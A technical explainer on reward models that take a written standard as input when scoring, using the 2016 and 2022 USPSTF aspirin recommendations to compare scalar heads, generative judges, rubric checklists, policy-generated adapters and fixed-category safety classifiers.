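# Reward models that read the current guideline when they score

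## Why put the standard in the reward model's input

A reward model scores an AI system's answers. Developers use the scores to train the system to give higher-scoring answers, or to choose which of several answers to show a user. Every score depends on a standard, the rules for judging one answer better than another. The standard may be a clinical protocol for a medical assistant, a regulation for a bank's chatbot, or a style guide for a news agency.

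Most reward models learn their standard during training and store it in their weights. A reward model can instead receive the standard as text, such as a protocol or style guide, along with the question and answer each time it scores. This design is attractive because protocols go out of date, and a developer could replace the document without retraining the model. How far the scores follow the new document, and how far they still follow what the model learned in training, has to be tested empirically.

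### How preferences become a score

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem that tasks such as answering emails or running a business, unlike games, have no built-in score. It proposes training a separate model on human feedback to provide the score, then using that score to train the AI system by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

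About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred ("chosen") and a rejected answer, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. The developers took a language model with 6 billion parameters, replaced the layer that turns its internal state into words with one that outputs a single number, usually called a scalar reward head, and trained the model to produce that number.

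The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the question, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points costs 0.13. The same pair ranked the wrong way round costs 2.13, so most of the pressure falls on the mistakes. Only differences matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: add 5 to every score and no probability changes. A reward of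 3 means nothing by itself.

After training the reward model, OpenAI had the language model answer more prompts, used the reward model to score the answers, and adjusted the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

### Where the annotators' guideline goes

OpenAI gave the contractors detailed written instructions for each task and answered questions about them in a shared chat room. The instructions influence which answer in a pair gets the label "chosen", but their text doesn't appear in the formula above. The reward model therefore has to infer the rule from thousands of labeled pairs.

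Much of a guideline is lost when a reward model learns it only through preference labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method as compressing a high-dimensional evaluation into one number. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that most preference datasets record which answer won but not why, and that many public ones don't document their criteria at all. The labels also reflect influences other than the guideline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Even careful annotators who share a guideline disagree. The InstructGPT contractors, who worked from the same instructions, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time.

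The InstructGPT project also changed its standard partway through. While the contractors were producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model's input was a question and an answer, with no place to state the new priority.

Standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier paper on summaries, describes a concern about "labeler drift", a gradual change in the criteria that annotators apply. Most batches included a fixed type of comparison to catch the drift. But each new reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far, so labels based on any older criteria stayed in the training data.

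### One patient, two editions

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) grades preventive services such as screening tests and medication. Its grades determine which services most American insurers must cover without a copay, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

Suppose a 62-year-old asks a medical assistant whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day. They have never had a heart attack or stroke, their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 12 percent, they have no particular risk of bleeding, and they can expect to live well beyond another decade. Here are two candidate answers.

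Answer A: "This is a decision to make with your doctor. At your level of risk, daily aspirin can lower the chance of a first heart attack or stroke, but it raises the chance of serious bleeding. It is more likely to be worthwhile if you are willing to take it every day for at least ten years."

Answer B: "I would advise you not to start. In people 60 or older who have never had a heart attack or stroke, starting aspirin has no net benefit, because the bleeding it causes offsets what it prevents."

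Answer A is better under USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), which gives aspirin a grade C for people aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10 percent or more. That grade makes taking aspirin an individual decision, and Answer B doesn't offer the patient that choice. Answer B is better under USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), which recommends against starting aspirin at 60 or older (grade D). Answer A still treats that as an open question.

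The revision reached well beyond this patient. For people with a ten-year risk of at least 10 percent and no raised risk of bleeding, every age group got a different grade:

| Age | 2016 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | insufficient evidence (I) | individual decision (C) |
| 50 to 59 | start aspirin (B) | individual decision (C) |
| 60 to 69 | individual decision (C) | do not start (D) |
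| 70 and over | insufficient evidence (I) | do not start (D) |

New evidence prompted the change. In the pooled trials the Task Force reviewed for 2022, low-dose aspirin was associated with 12 percent lower odds of a nonfatal heart attack and 58 percent higher odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding, and the absolute harm from bleeding grows with age. In 2016 the panel had counted protection against colorectal cancer as a benefit of aspirin, but in 2022 it judged the evidence for that inadequate. An answer that cites this benefit would have earned credit for it under the 2016 edition but is in error under the 2022 one.

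A conventional reward model cannot adjust to this change. The question and answers are the same, so the function $r(x, y)$ returns the same two scores as before, and if the model ranked Answer A first in 2021, it still does today. Adding the date to the question would help only if the model had already learned which rule went with which date.

To repair it, the developers would first need annotators who judge answers by the 2022 text. Adding their labels to the old ones is not enough. Suppose 900 old labels favour Answer A and 100 new ones favour Answer B. A model free to fit this pair gives Answer A a probability of 0.9, which by the formula puts the outdated answer ahead by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. The developers therefore have to find the old labels and remove or redo them, which is tedious if the data do not record the rule behind each choice. They then have to retrain the model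 and validate it again, because changing the weights can alter scores on questions unrelated to aspirin.

### The document as a third input

A document-reading reward model takes one more argument. With $D$ for the text that states the standard, the score changes from $r(x, y)$ to $r(x, y, D)$. The aspirin case then requires

$$r(x, y_A, D_{2016}) > r(x, y_B, D_{2016}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x, y_A, D_{2022}) < r(x, y_B, D_{2022})$$

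with the same weights in all four terms. On paper, the developers' whole task in April 2022 shrinks to exchanging one file for another. They need no fresh labels and no training run for the reward model.

The extra argument is useful when standards differ between settings, as well as when they change over the years. Yu and colleagues, whose reward model scores answers by a principle supplied in plain language, give the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. The same two answers to the same question may deserve opposite rankings in the two settings, and a single $r(x, y)$ cannot produce both rankings.

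In practice the scorer is usually a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, with the standard in its prompt. A judge becomes a reward model when its scores are used for training. Putting the standard in the prompt is already common in evaluation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies in which judges assessed clinical text. Nearly all of the studies steered the judge through its prompt, often by including scoring criteria, and some also supplied retrieved clinical guidelines or drug references.

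The idea predates the practice. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested modelling the reward function as conditioned on natural language instructions. They had in mind an agent with many possible goals in one environment, where the instruction would be a human-readable label for the current task, rather than a model that had to follow revised regulations. They expected language to make feedback more natural to give, generalisation better and interpretation easier. They also thought a separate channel for instructions would be easier to protect and harder to spoof than instructions mixed in with the agent's other observations. One of their warnings has held up well. By default, a reward model's internal representations might not correspond neatly to short expressions in natural language, and developers would probably have to train for that correspondence.

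This design differs from training on a constitution, a written list of principles for an AI system's conduct. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses such principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human labels on harmlessness. Developers then fit a reward model to those labels, but it is again an $r(x, y)$, which does not read the principles when it scores. The principles end up in its weights and in those of the model trained on its scores. If developers amend the constitution, the change has no effect until they generate new labels and retrain both models, although this is cheaper than hiring annotators. With $r(x, y, D)$, the text stays outside the reward model's weights, so developers can replace it after training.

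### The argument and its premises

The promise of the design fits into one sentence: replace the document and you replace the standard. As an argument it has four premises.

1. Somebody can state the standard as criteria, meaning requirements that a judge can check one at a time.
2. The version in force, the edition that applies on the date in question, reaches the judge.
3. The judge's verdict depends on that text, even where the text contradicts the judge's prior, which is what it would say from its training alone.
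4. A changed score changes the trained model, the one that writes the answers.

The argument depends on all of them holding together. If each held independently in 90 percent of cases, the new document would govern the outcome in only about 66 percent.

Each can fail in the aspirin case. "Advises against starting aspirin" is a good criterion for a 62-year-old. For a 55-year-old, the 2022 edition calls for a shared decision that weighs the patient's own values, so it is much less clear what a judge should check for. A hasty summary could also omit the recommendation's limits. It covers only people who have neither known cardiovascular disease nor a raised risk of bleeding, and it concerns starting aspirin. The balance of benefits and harms is different for someone already taking it.

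Supplying the current guideline to the reward model is an engineering task, and a faulty system can supply an outdated edition instead. The Task Force keeps both editions on its website under similar titles. A notice at the top of the 2016 page marks it as out of date, but a search tool that extracts a paragraph from the middle of that page will omit the notice.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the judge's verdict depends on the text. A judge whose prior already favours Answer B will give the right verdict under the 2022 edition whether or not it uses the document, so its developers would have no reason to suspect a problem until the next revision. A failure of this premise also has the least obvious remedy. A team can rewrite a vague criterion or repair a search index, but the prior is in the judge's weights, where the older kind of reward model stored its whole standard.

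The step from score to trained model can fail. Leike and colleagues called this failure the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward a system receives and the reward it appears, from its behaviour, to be optimising. Training may stall, or the system may never produce the kind of answer that the new standard favours. If every sampled answer to the 62-year-old resembles Answer A, a reward model given the 2022 text has no Answer B to reward. How soon a new document takes effect also depends on how developers use the scores. It can take effect with the next question if the reward model selects among finished answers, but if the scores are a training signal, the model that talks to patients keeps the 2016 standard in its weights until someone trains it again.

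## How a document can enter the score

The document $D$ can affect the score $r(x, y, D)$ in several ways. With the 2022 aspirin recommendation, for example, a developer could give the text to a model that outputs a score directly, ask a judge model to reason about the text before scoring, break the text into a checklist, or convert it into a change in the model's weights. These designs differ in what the developer has to edit when the next edition comes out and in how much computation it takes to score each answer.

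### A scalar head that reads the document

The smallest change to a conventional reward model is to add the document to its input. The model reads the document, the question and the answer as one text, and its scalar reward head outputs a score. Training can still use the Bradley-Terry formula, with $r(x, y, D)$ in place of $r(x, y)$.

If the documents in the training data always favour the answer that annotators would have preferred anyway, the model can ignore the documents and still fit every pair. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ruled this out with more than 20,000 examples in which the preference depends on the context. Each question comes with two answers and two contexts, and the better answer under one context is the worse one under the other. For example, one question asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs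 on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and a one-sentence criterion determines which is better.

Without the criterion, every model tested picked the right answer about half the time, as it should. With the criterion in its input, a reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 86.7 percent, although its original training had not included such contexts. Fine-tuning on the reversing examples raised this to 98.5 percent. The test items were deliberately easy, and the contexts were a sentence or a short paragraph, much simpler than a regulation with exceptions.

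The models did worse on a harsher test, in which Pitis and colleagues told them to look for bad examples and give poor answers higher ratings. The answer pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, so a model that followed the instruction would mostly disagree with the users. The fine-tuned model agreed with the users 77.2 percent of the time without the instruction and 51.8 percent of the time with it, so the instruction weakened the learned preference but did not reverse it. On another dataset, agreement fell well below half, to 29.3 percent.

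The same paper splits the error of such a model into two parts. For a fixed pair of answers, let $\Delta_D$ be the lead that Answer B should have under document $D$, and $\hat\Delta_D$ the lead that the model gives it. If the model should have received $D$ but received $D'$, then

$$|\Delta_D - \hat\Delta_{D'}| \le |\Delta_D - \hat\Delta_D| + |\hat\Delta_D - \hat\Delta_{D'}|$$

The first term on the right is the model's error with the correct document, and the second is the effect of supplying the wrong one. Suppose Answer B should lead by 2 points under the 2022 aspirin edition. The model gives it a lead of 1.5 with that edition and −1.5 with the 2016 edition. If the developer supplies the old file by mistake, the error is 3.5 points, of which 0.5 comes from the model's judgement and 3 from the file. A model that ignores its documents has a second term of zero, since outdated files don't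 affect its scores, but it also can't benefit from current ones.

With a scalar head, the developer edits only the document. Scoring an answer takes little compute, because the model reads the three texts in one pass and writes nothing. But the developer gets only a number. If Answer A still scores higher under the 2022 text, the developer can't tell from the score whether the model missed just the age limit or ignored the whole document.

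### A judge that reasons before it scores

A generative judge gets the same three texts and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, so the developer may not need to train a reward model. The prompt includes the standard, so the developer updates the prompt when a new edition comes out. The reasoning may mention the passage that the judge applied, which helps people find mistakes, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the passage determined the score.

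Developers can ask for the verdict in several formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, it compares two answers and picks the better one. In listwise scoring, it ranks or scores all the candidates together.

The format affects how much computation scoring takes and what information the result contains. Suppose the trained model has written sixteen answers to the aspirin question. Pointwise scoring takes sixteen calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the developer also reverses each pair to check that the order doesn't affect the result. Listwise scoring takes one call with a very long prompt.

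Pointwise scores are coarse, since sixteen whole-number scores from 1 to 10 must include at least one tie. Their advantage is that they can all be low. If all sixteen answers leave the aspirin decision open, which is wrong under the 2022 edition, a pointwise judge can give each a 2, but a pairwise judge still has to pick a winner from each pair.

The reward model of Yu and colleagues, which takes a principle in plain language, is a generative judge of this kind. DeepSeek-GRM also uses principles, but it generates its own from its weights and each question before scoring, so a developer has no file to replace.

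### A checklist and a fixed sum

With a checklist, the judge does only part of the scoring. The developer turns the document into criteria, the judge gives a verdict on each one, and a fixed formula combines the verdicts into a score.

HealthBench, a widely used test of medical answers, works this way. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, which 262 physicians wrote. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule in full. Each criterion $j$ carries $w_j$ points, from −10 to 10 but never zero. The judge sets $z_j$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The score for the answer is

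$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Criteria with negative points describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points available. HealthBench then averages the scores over all conversations and clips the average to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a developer turns the 2022 aspirin recommendation into three criteria for the 62-year-old, with these points:

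| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against starting daily aspirin | +8 | no | yes |
| Mentions that aspirin can cause bleeding | +4 | yes | yes |
| Presents starting aspirin as possibly worthwhile | −6 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | (4 − 6) / 12 = −0.17 | (8 + 4) / 12 = 1 |

For the 2016 edition, the developer would rewrite the first and third lines. The first would reward an answer that treats aspirin as an individual decision, and the third would penalise one that rules it out. The bleeding criterion could stay. Answer A would then score 1 and Answer B −0.17. The developer can calculate these scores before running the judge, as long as the judge correctly identifies what each answer recommends.

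Small choices in the formula matter more once the scores are used for training. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, rather than only the average. Answer A's −0.17 then becomes 0. An answer that only says "Ask your doctor" meets none of the three criteria and also scores 0. Training on these scores would therefore not favor an unhelpful answer over outdated advice.

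The wording of a criterion can also shift the score. If the developer replaces the third line with "Does not present starting aspirin as worthwhile" and gives it +6, Answer A scores 4/18, or 0.22, although neither the answer nor the standard has changed. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, proposes a correction based on the lowest score each rubric allows. In the aspirin example, the possible totals run from −6 to 12, a range of 18 points. Answer A's total of −2 is 4 points above the minimum, so its corrected score is also 4/18 under the original wording.

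Verdicts can have more than two levels. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply to the patient. On three of its five dimensions, an answer earns a criterion's full points for meeting it, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission, and loses half for an error. One answer with seven applicable criteria met one, partly met three and omitted three, and scored 35.71 points. Without partial credit, it would have scored 14.29. Separating errors from omissions also suits the aspirin case, where recommending an outdated treatment is worse than leaving it out.

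Longer lists of criteria take more computation to check. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so checking them separately for sixteen answers takes roughly 160 verdicts. Much of this computation goes to rereading the same conversation, which developers can avoid. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter verifier that processes the conversation and answer once, then evaluates all the criteria against the stored result. It checked 1,000 criteria against a text of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) in 1.8 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor.

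Their design also keeps each criterion from influencing the others, so if a developer rewrites one line of the checklist, the verdicts on the other lines stay exactly the same. The verdicts are fast but not reliable. On 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models marked 19 to 26 percent of violated criteria as satisfied, usually with high confidence.

Conditioning a reward model on separate rules goes back at least to Sparrow, a dialogue system DeepMind presented in 2022. Its reward model read each rule as free text and estimated the probability that an answer broke it. DeepMind trained it on only 23 rules and, as Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues point out, did not show that it could handle others.

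### Fixed sum or overall rating

A developer can score a response against a list of criteria without adding up separate verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed sum, which it calls explicit aggregation, with implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini scored them. A stronger language model had written a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the fixed sum, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding one earned points,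 and divided the points earned by the sum of all the weights.

The model trained on the overall rating performed best. It scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings without a rubric. Training on the fixed sum also improved on the original model, but Gunjal and colleagues found that the sum "can be brittle" and that its weights were hard to tune.

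One of their examples suggests why. A patient has severe acidosis, and the standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 units of bicarbonate. The safe answer is to give about 150 units in the first four hours. An answer that recommended all 780, about five times the safe amount, would fail the criteria on dosing and overcorrection. But it could still earn 1.0 for using the right formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data correctly, for a total of 1.7 out of 5.3, or about a third of the available credit. A judge giving an overall rating can treat the dose as disqualifying, but with a fixed sum this is possible only if the developer foresaw the problem and set the weights accordingly.

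The overall rating also requires fewer calls to the judge. The medical rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, so scoring sixteen answers would take about 120 calls with separate checks, but only sixteen with overall ratings.

These results are weaker evidence for document-reading reward models than they may seem. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may reflect that model's grading tendencies. The gain of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less affected by this problem. More importantly, Gunjal and colleagues compared ways of combining criteria but did not replace one standard with a conflicting one.

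Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did no harm. The trained model scored 38.8 percent on a HealthBench subset without them and 37.2 percent with them. If the judge weights the criteria itself, a revision that keeps the same criteria but puts truthfulness ahead of helpfulness may have little effect on its ratings. If the score were a fixed weighted sum instead, the developer would change the weights and know how that affects the score.

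### Adapter weights generated from the text

All the designs so far supply the text again for every answer. A developer could instead process it once and convert it into weights. The usual tool for a small change to a model's weights is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. Normally, developers find $A$ and $B$ by training on examples, so a new standard would need a new training run.

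In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. A frozen embedding model turns each written safety policy into a vector. Trainable layers then combine the vectors of the policies that the developer has not switched off. Another network generates the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ from the combined vector, and the system adds their product to the weights of a frozen language model.

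To train the hypernetwork, Pathmanathan and Huang collected answers that the language model gave with and without a policy in its prompt. They then taught the hypernetwork to produce adapters that lead the model to the matching answer when the prompt contains no policy. In the last stage, the preferred answer reverses when the policy is switched on or off, much as in the reversing examples for the scalar reward model.

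With all policies active, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 97.6 percent of the test prompts, versus 93.6 percent with the policies in its prompt. It used an average of 577 tokens per answer instead of 2,082. Training a separate model for every combination of policies would also have kept prompts short, but eight policies would require 256 models.

The adapters in this experiment change the model that writes the answers. To build a reward model this way, a developer would attach the adapters to a judge and train the hypernetwork on verdicts. The hypernetwork would then run once for each new document, and the judge would score answers without reading the document. Pathmanathan and Huang did not test this.

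They also tested a limited kind of change by switching familiar policies on and off, including pairs never switched off together in training, but they did not report how the system handles a newly written policy. The two aspirin editions address the same question but make different recommendations. It is unclear whether the embedding captures such a difference well enough to produce the right adapter. The developer couldn't check by reading the adapter, since it consists only of numbers.

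When Pathmanathan and Huang switched off the policy on violence, the answers stayed almost as safe as before. They attribute this to the original model's training, which had already taught it to refuse such requests.

### Classifiers with a fixed list of categories

Some safety classifiers let developers adjust the standard they apply but not replace it freely. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for conversations, checks for 14 categories of harm, and LlavaGuard checks images for nine. According to Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a developer can exempt a category in either system. LlavaGuard also allows some changes to the rules within its categories, but no new categories. Structural changes to Llama Guard require retraining.

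Exemptions are enough when a new standard only permits more, but not when it prohibits something new. Piao and colleagues wrote five policies of increasing strictness for the same set of images. Under the most permissive policy, none of the images is unsafe, so a developer could approximate it by exempting every category. The strictest prohibits any image of a kiss, and no combination of exemptions can produce that rule. Exemptions could not implement the aspirin revision either, because switching off a category for medical advice would not change "decide with your doctor" to "do not start".

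A written standard doesn't guarantee flexibility either. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against misuse of its models, have the same limit as Constitutional AI. The constitution shapes the training data, but the classifier doesn't read it when scoring.

### What a checklist shows and what it can lose

A developer who has to defend a score will usually want the checklist, because it shows which requirement Answer A lost points on and how many. A revision to the guideline changes particular lines of the checklist, and if the developer has stored the verdicts on old answers, only those lines need new ones. A whole-text judge doesn't give this breakdown, so if its rating drops from 7 to 4 under the new edition, the developer has to rely on its explanation to find out why.

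The full text works better than the checklist when a case falls outside the rule. Suppose another 62-year-old, who had a heart attack last year, asks about starting aspirin. The 2022 recommendation excludes people with known cardiovascular disease, and a judge with the full text can see that. The three-line checklist omits this exclusion, so a judge using it would give 8 points for advising this patient against aspirin, even though the recommendation doesn't support that advice for them.

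Developers can write such limits into the criteria. The verifier of Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues can return "yes", "no" or "not applicable". But it also returns "not applicable" when the conversation doesn't contain enough information to decide, and the two situations may call for different responses. The verifier doesn't model dependencies between criteria, so if one requirement overrides another, the developer has to build that into the wording or the formula.

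Their experiments show that splitting rules into simple questions can help one judge and hurt another. They had GPT-5.4 split the rules in DynaBench, a set of 543 test dialogues with about 14 written rules each. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. Google's Gemma 4, a general-purpose judge with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.922 with the original rules and 0.807 with the questions. An earlier version of their own verifier scored 0.850 with the questions and 0.727 with one question per whole rule.

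Almost all of the decline in Gemma's score came from violations it missed. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues found that rules phrased as questions made Gemma less likely to return a failing verdict, and they attribute the decline to this rather than to lost context.

Using both forms gave the best result. The verifier checked the split questions and picked the three rules most likely to have been broken, and Gemma then judged the dialogue against the original wording of those three. This raised F1 to 0.946. The result depended on the quality of the shortlist, and F1 fell to 0.675 when the three rules were chosen at random.

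## Turning a guideline into criteria a judge can apply

The three-line aspirin checklist is short because it was meant for one patient. The 2022 recommendation behind it depends on age, cardiovascular risk, medical history and whether the person already takes aspirin. Somebody has to turn that recommendation into criteria a judge can check. If those criteria are wrong, the judge can apply every one correctly and still enforce the wrong standard.

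### What a flat criterion loses

The first line of the checklist, "Advises against starting daily aspirin", is right for the 62-year-old. Suppose a developer applies it to everyone who asks about aspirin:

| Person asking | Position under the 2022 edition | Effect of the flat criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 62, no heart disease, no raised bleeding risk | Do not start | Correct |
| 55, the same, ten-year risk 12 percent | Individual decision | Penalizes the recommended discussion |
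| 55, the same, ten-year risk 6 percent | No grade, since the rule for this age starts at 10 percent | Gives points with no basis in the document |
| 66, has taken aspirin since 57 | Do not stop without consulting a clinician | Tests for advice on a different question |

USPSTF's summary for clinicians shortens the rule for older adults to "Do not initiate aspirin for the primary prevention of CVD" (cardiovascular disease). The words "initiate" and "primary prevention" still exclude people who already take aspirin or have had a heart attack or stroke. A developer who shortens the line further to "Advises against aspirin" removes both limits.

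A correct criterion needs conditions for when it applies, as well as a test for the answer:

- It applies if the person is 60 or older, does not yet take aspirin and wants to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, with no signs or history of cardiovascular disease and no raised risk of bleeding.
- An answer meets it by advising against starting, and fails it by recommending aspirin or leaving the choice open.
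- If the conversation doesn't mention one of the conditions, such as past stomach ulcers, an answer can still meet the criterion by stating that condition along with its advice.
- For people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year risk of at least 10 percent, the judge uses the criteria for an individual decision instead.

For an individual decision, the judge has to check whether the answer covers the possible benefit, the risk of bleeding, and how the person feels about the trade-off and about taking a pill every day.

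The 10 percent threshold also depends on a second document. USPSTF suggests estimating the risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a calculator from two American heart associations that uses age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. It adds that the equations overestimated risk in many validation studies. A judge that receives only the aspirin text can't reproduce the estimate. If the associations revised their equations, some 55-year-olds would cross the threshold without any change to the aspirin recommendation.

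Some evidence suggests that specific, structured criteria help a judge agree with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, compares a judge that uses a tree of yes-or-no criteria with one that follows general principles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a panel of six experts, the tree scored 0.876 and the principles scored 0.291. The tree was both more specific and more structured than the principles, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

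### Several routes to the same recommendation

Guidelines also describe the steps that lead to a recommendation, and a developer may want to reward a model for following those steps. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) calls such a sequence of conditions and actions a decision flow. For the 62-year-old, one flow runs from "60 or older" through "no cardiovascular disease" and "no raised bleeding risk" to "do not start aspirin".

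They identify two problems with rewarding a flow. The first, path multiplicity, is that several valid flows can support the same answer. In their example, a British and a Brazilian guideline recommend the same blood test for chest pain but reach it by different steps. A reward based on one flow penalizes a model that follows the other. A checklist can have the same problem. The criterion "States the ten-year risk" would penalize Answer B, although for a 62-year-old the recommendation doesn't depend on that number.

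The other problem is that a valid flow can end at a step that doesn't answer the patient's question. For the 55-year-old at 12 percent risk, the flow ends at "individual decision", but the patient asked whether to take aspirin and still needs help deciding. A model can also follow a valid flow and give a wrong answer, or reach the right answer through an invalid flow.

Bhatt and Zitnik's training method, GuIDER, addresses both problems. Each training case comes with a correct answer and a reference flow derived from a guideline. The reward takes four steps to calculate:

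1. The model, given a separate prompt, writes four candidate flows. Bhatt and Zitnik call the model in this role the controller.
2. Each candidate $z_m$ gets a score $s_m$ for how much of the reference flow it covers. Candidates with higher scores also get larger weights $w_m$, which add up to 1.
3. The model then writes its own flow $\hat z$ and a final answer. The program measures the word overlap $J$ between $\hat z$ and each candidate, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either.
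4. The process reward adds up the weighted overlaps, and it counts only if the final answer is correct.

In symbols,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{m} w_m\, s_m\, J(\hat z, z_m), \qquad R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{ans}}\, R_{\text{proc}}$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bhatt and Zitnik set $\lambda$ to 0.2. A correct answer with a process reward of 0.5 therefore earns 1.1 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well its flow matches.

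They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and tested it on MedGUIDE, a set of questions from cancer guidelines:

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then rewards for answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and reference flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
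| GuIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding the reference flows to the imitation stage raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. A model can evidently learn to write out a guideline's steps while getting more patients wrong. GuIDER did best on both measures. But it changes several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much the multiple flows contributed.

Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that the word overlap is a weak point. "Start aspirin" and "do not start aspirin" use largely the same words but have opposite meanings, while "avoid initiating acetylsalicylic acid" means the same as "do not start aspirin" but shares no words with it. Requiring a correct final answer limits the damage from matching opposite instructions but doesn't help with missed paraphrases.

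GuIDER uses the guideline in training, through the reference flows and the correct answers. The trained model works from the patient case alone, so it also isn't a reward model that reads the current guideline. After a guideline revision, a developer would have to derive new flows and answers and retrain the model.

### Whoever writes the criteria sets the standard

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of the grading at a time to test whether a judge seems too strict because the model itself is a harsh grader. For the main task, a security review, the team built 12 synthetic cloud systems with planted weaknesses and had judges grade reports on them. Because the team had planted the weaknesses, they knew which reports were correct.

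They varied the content of the criteria, the rendering (how the prompt presents them), the aggregation rule (how the verdicts combine) and the judge model. Unless stated otherwise, a report had to meet every criterion to pass. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed:

| Part varied | With hand-written criteria | With model-generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering: checklist, paragraph, or a 1-to-5 score for each criterion | 95.8 to 97.9% | 4.2 to 8.3% |
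| Judge: three Claude models | 95.8 to 100% | 0 to 4.2% |
| Aggregation: no failed criterion allowed, then one allowed | not compared | 5.6%, then 69.4% |

The result changes by about 90 points across a row, but by only a few when the rendering or the judge changes. The generated criteria included requirements that were not in the task, such as recommending a fix for each weakness. The aggregation row, which uses a different set of generated criteria and a larger set of reports, shows that a lenient aggregation rule can offset much of the damage from bad criteria.

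Under strict aggregation, where an answer must pass every criterion, small error rates compound. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5 percent of correct answers, and do so independently, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of correct answers pass, even though each criterion looks fairly accurate on its own.

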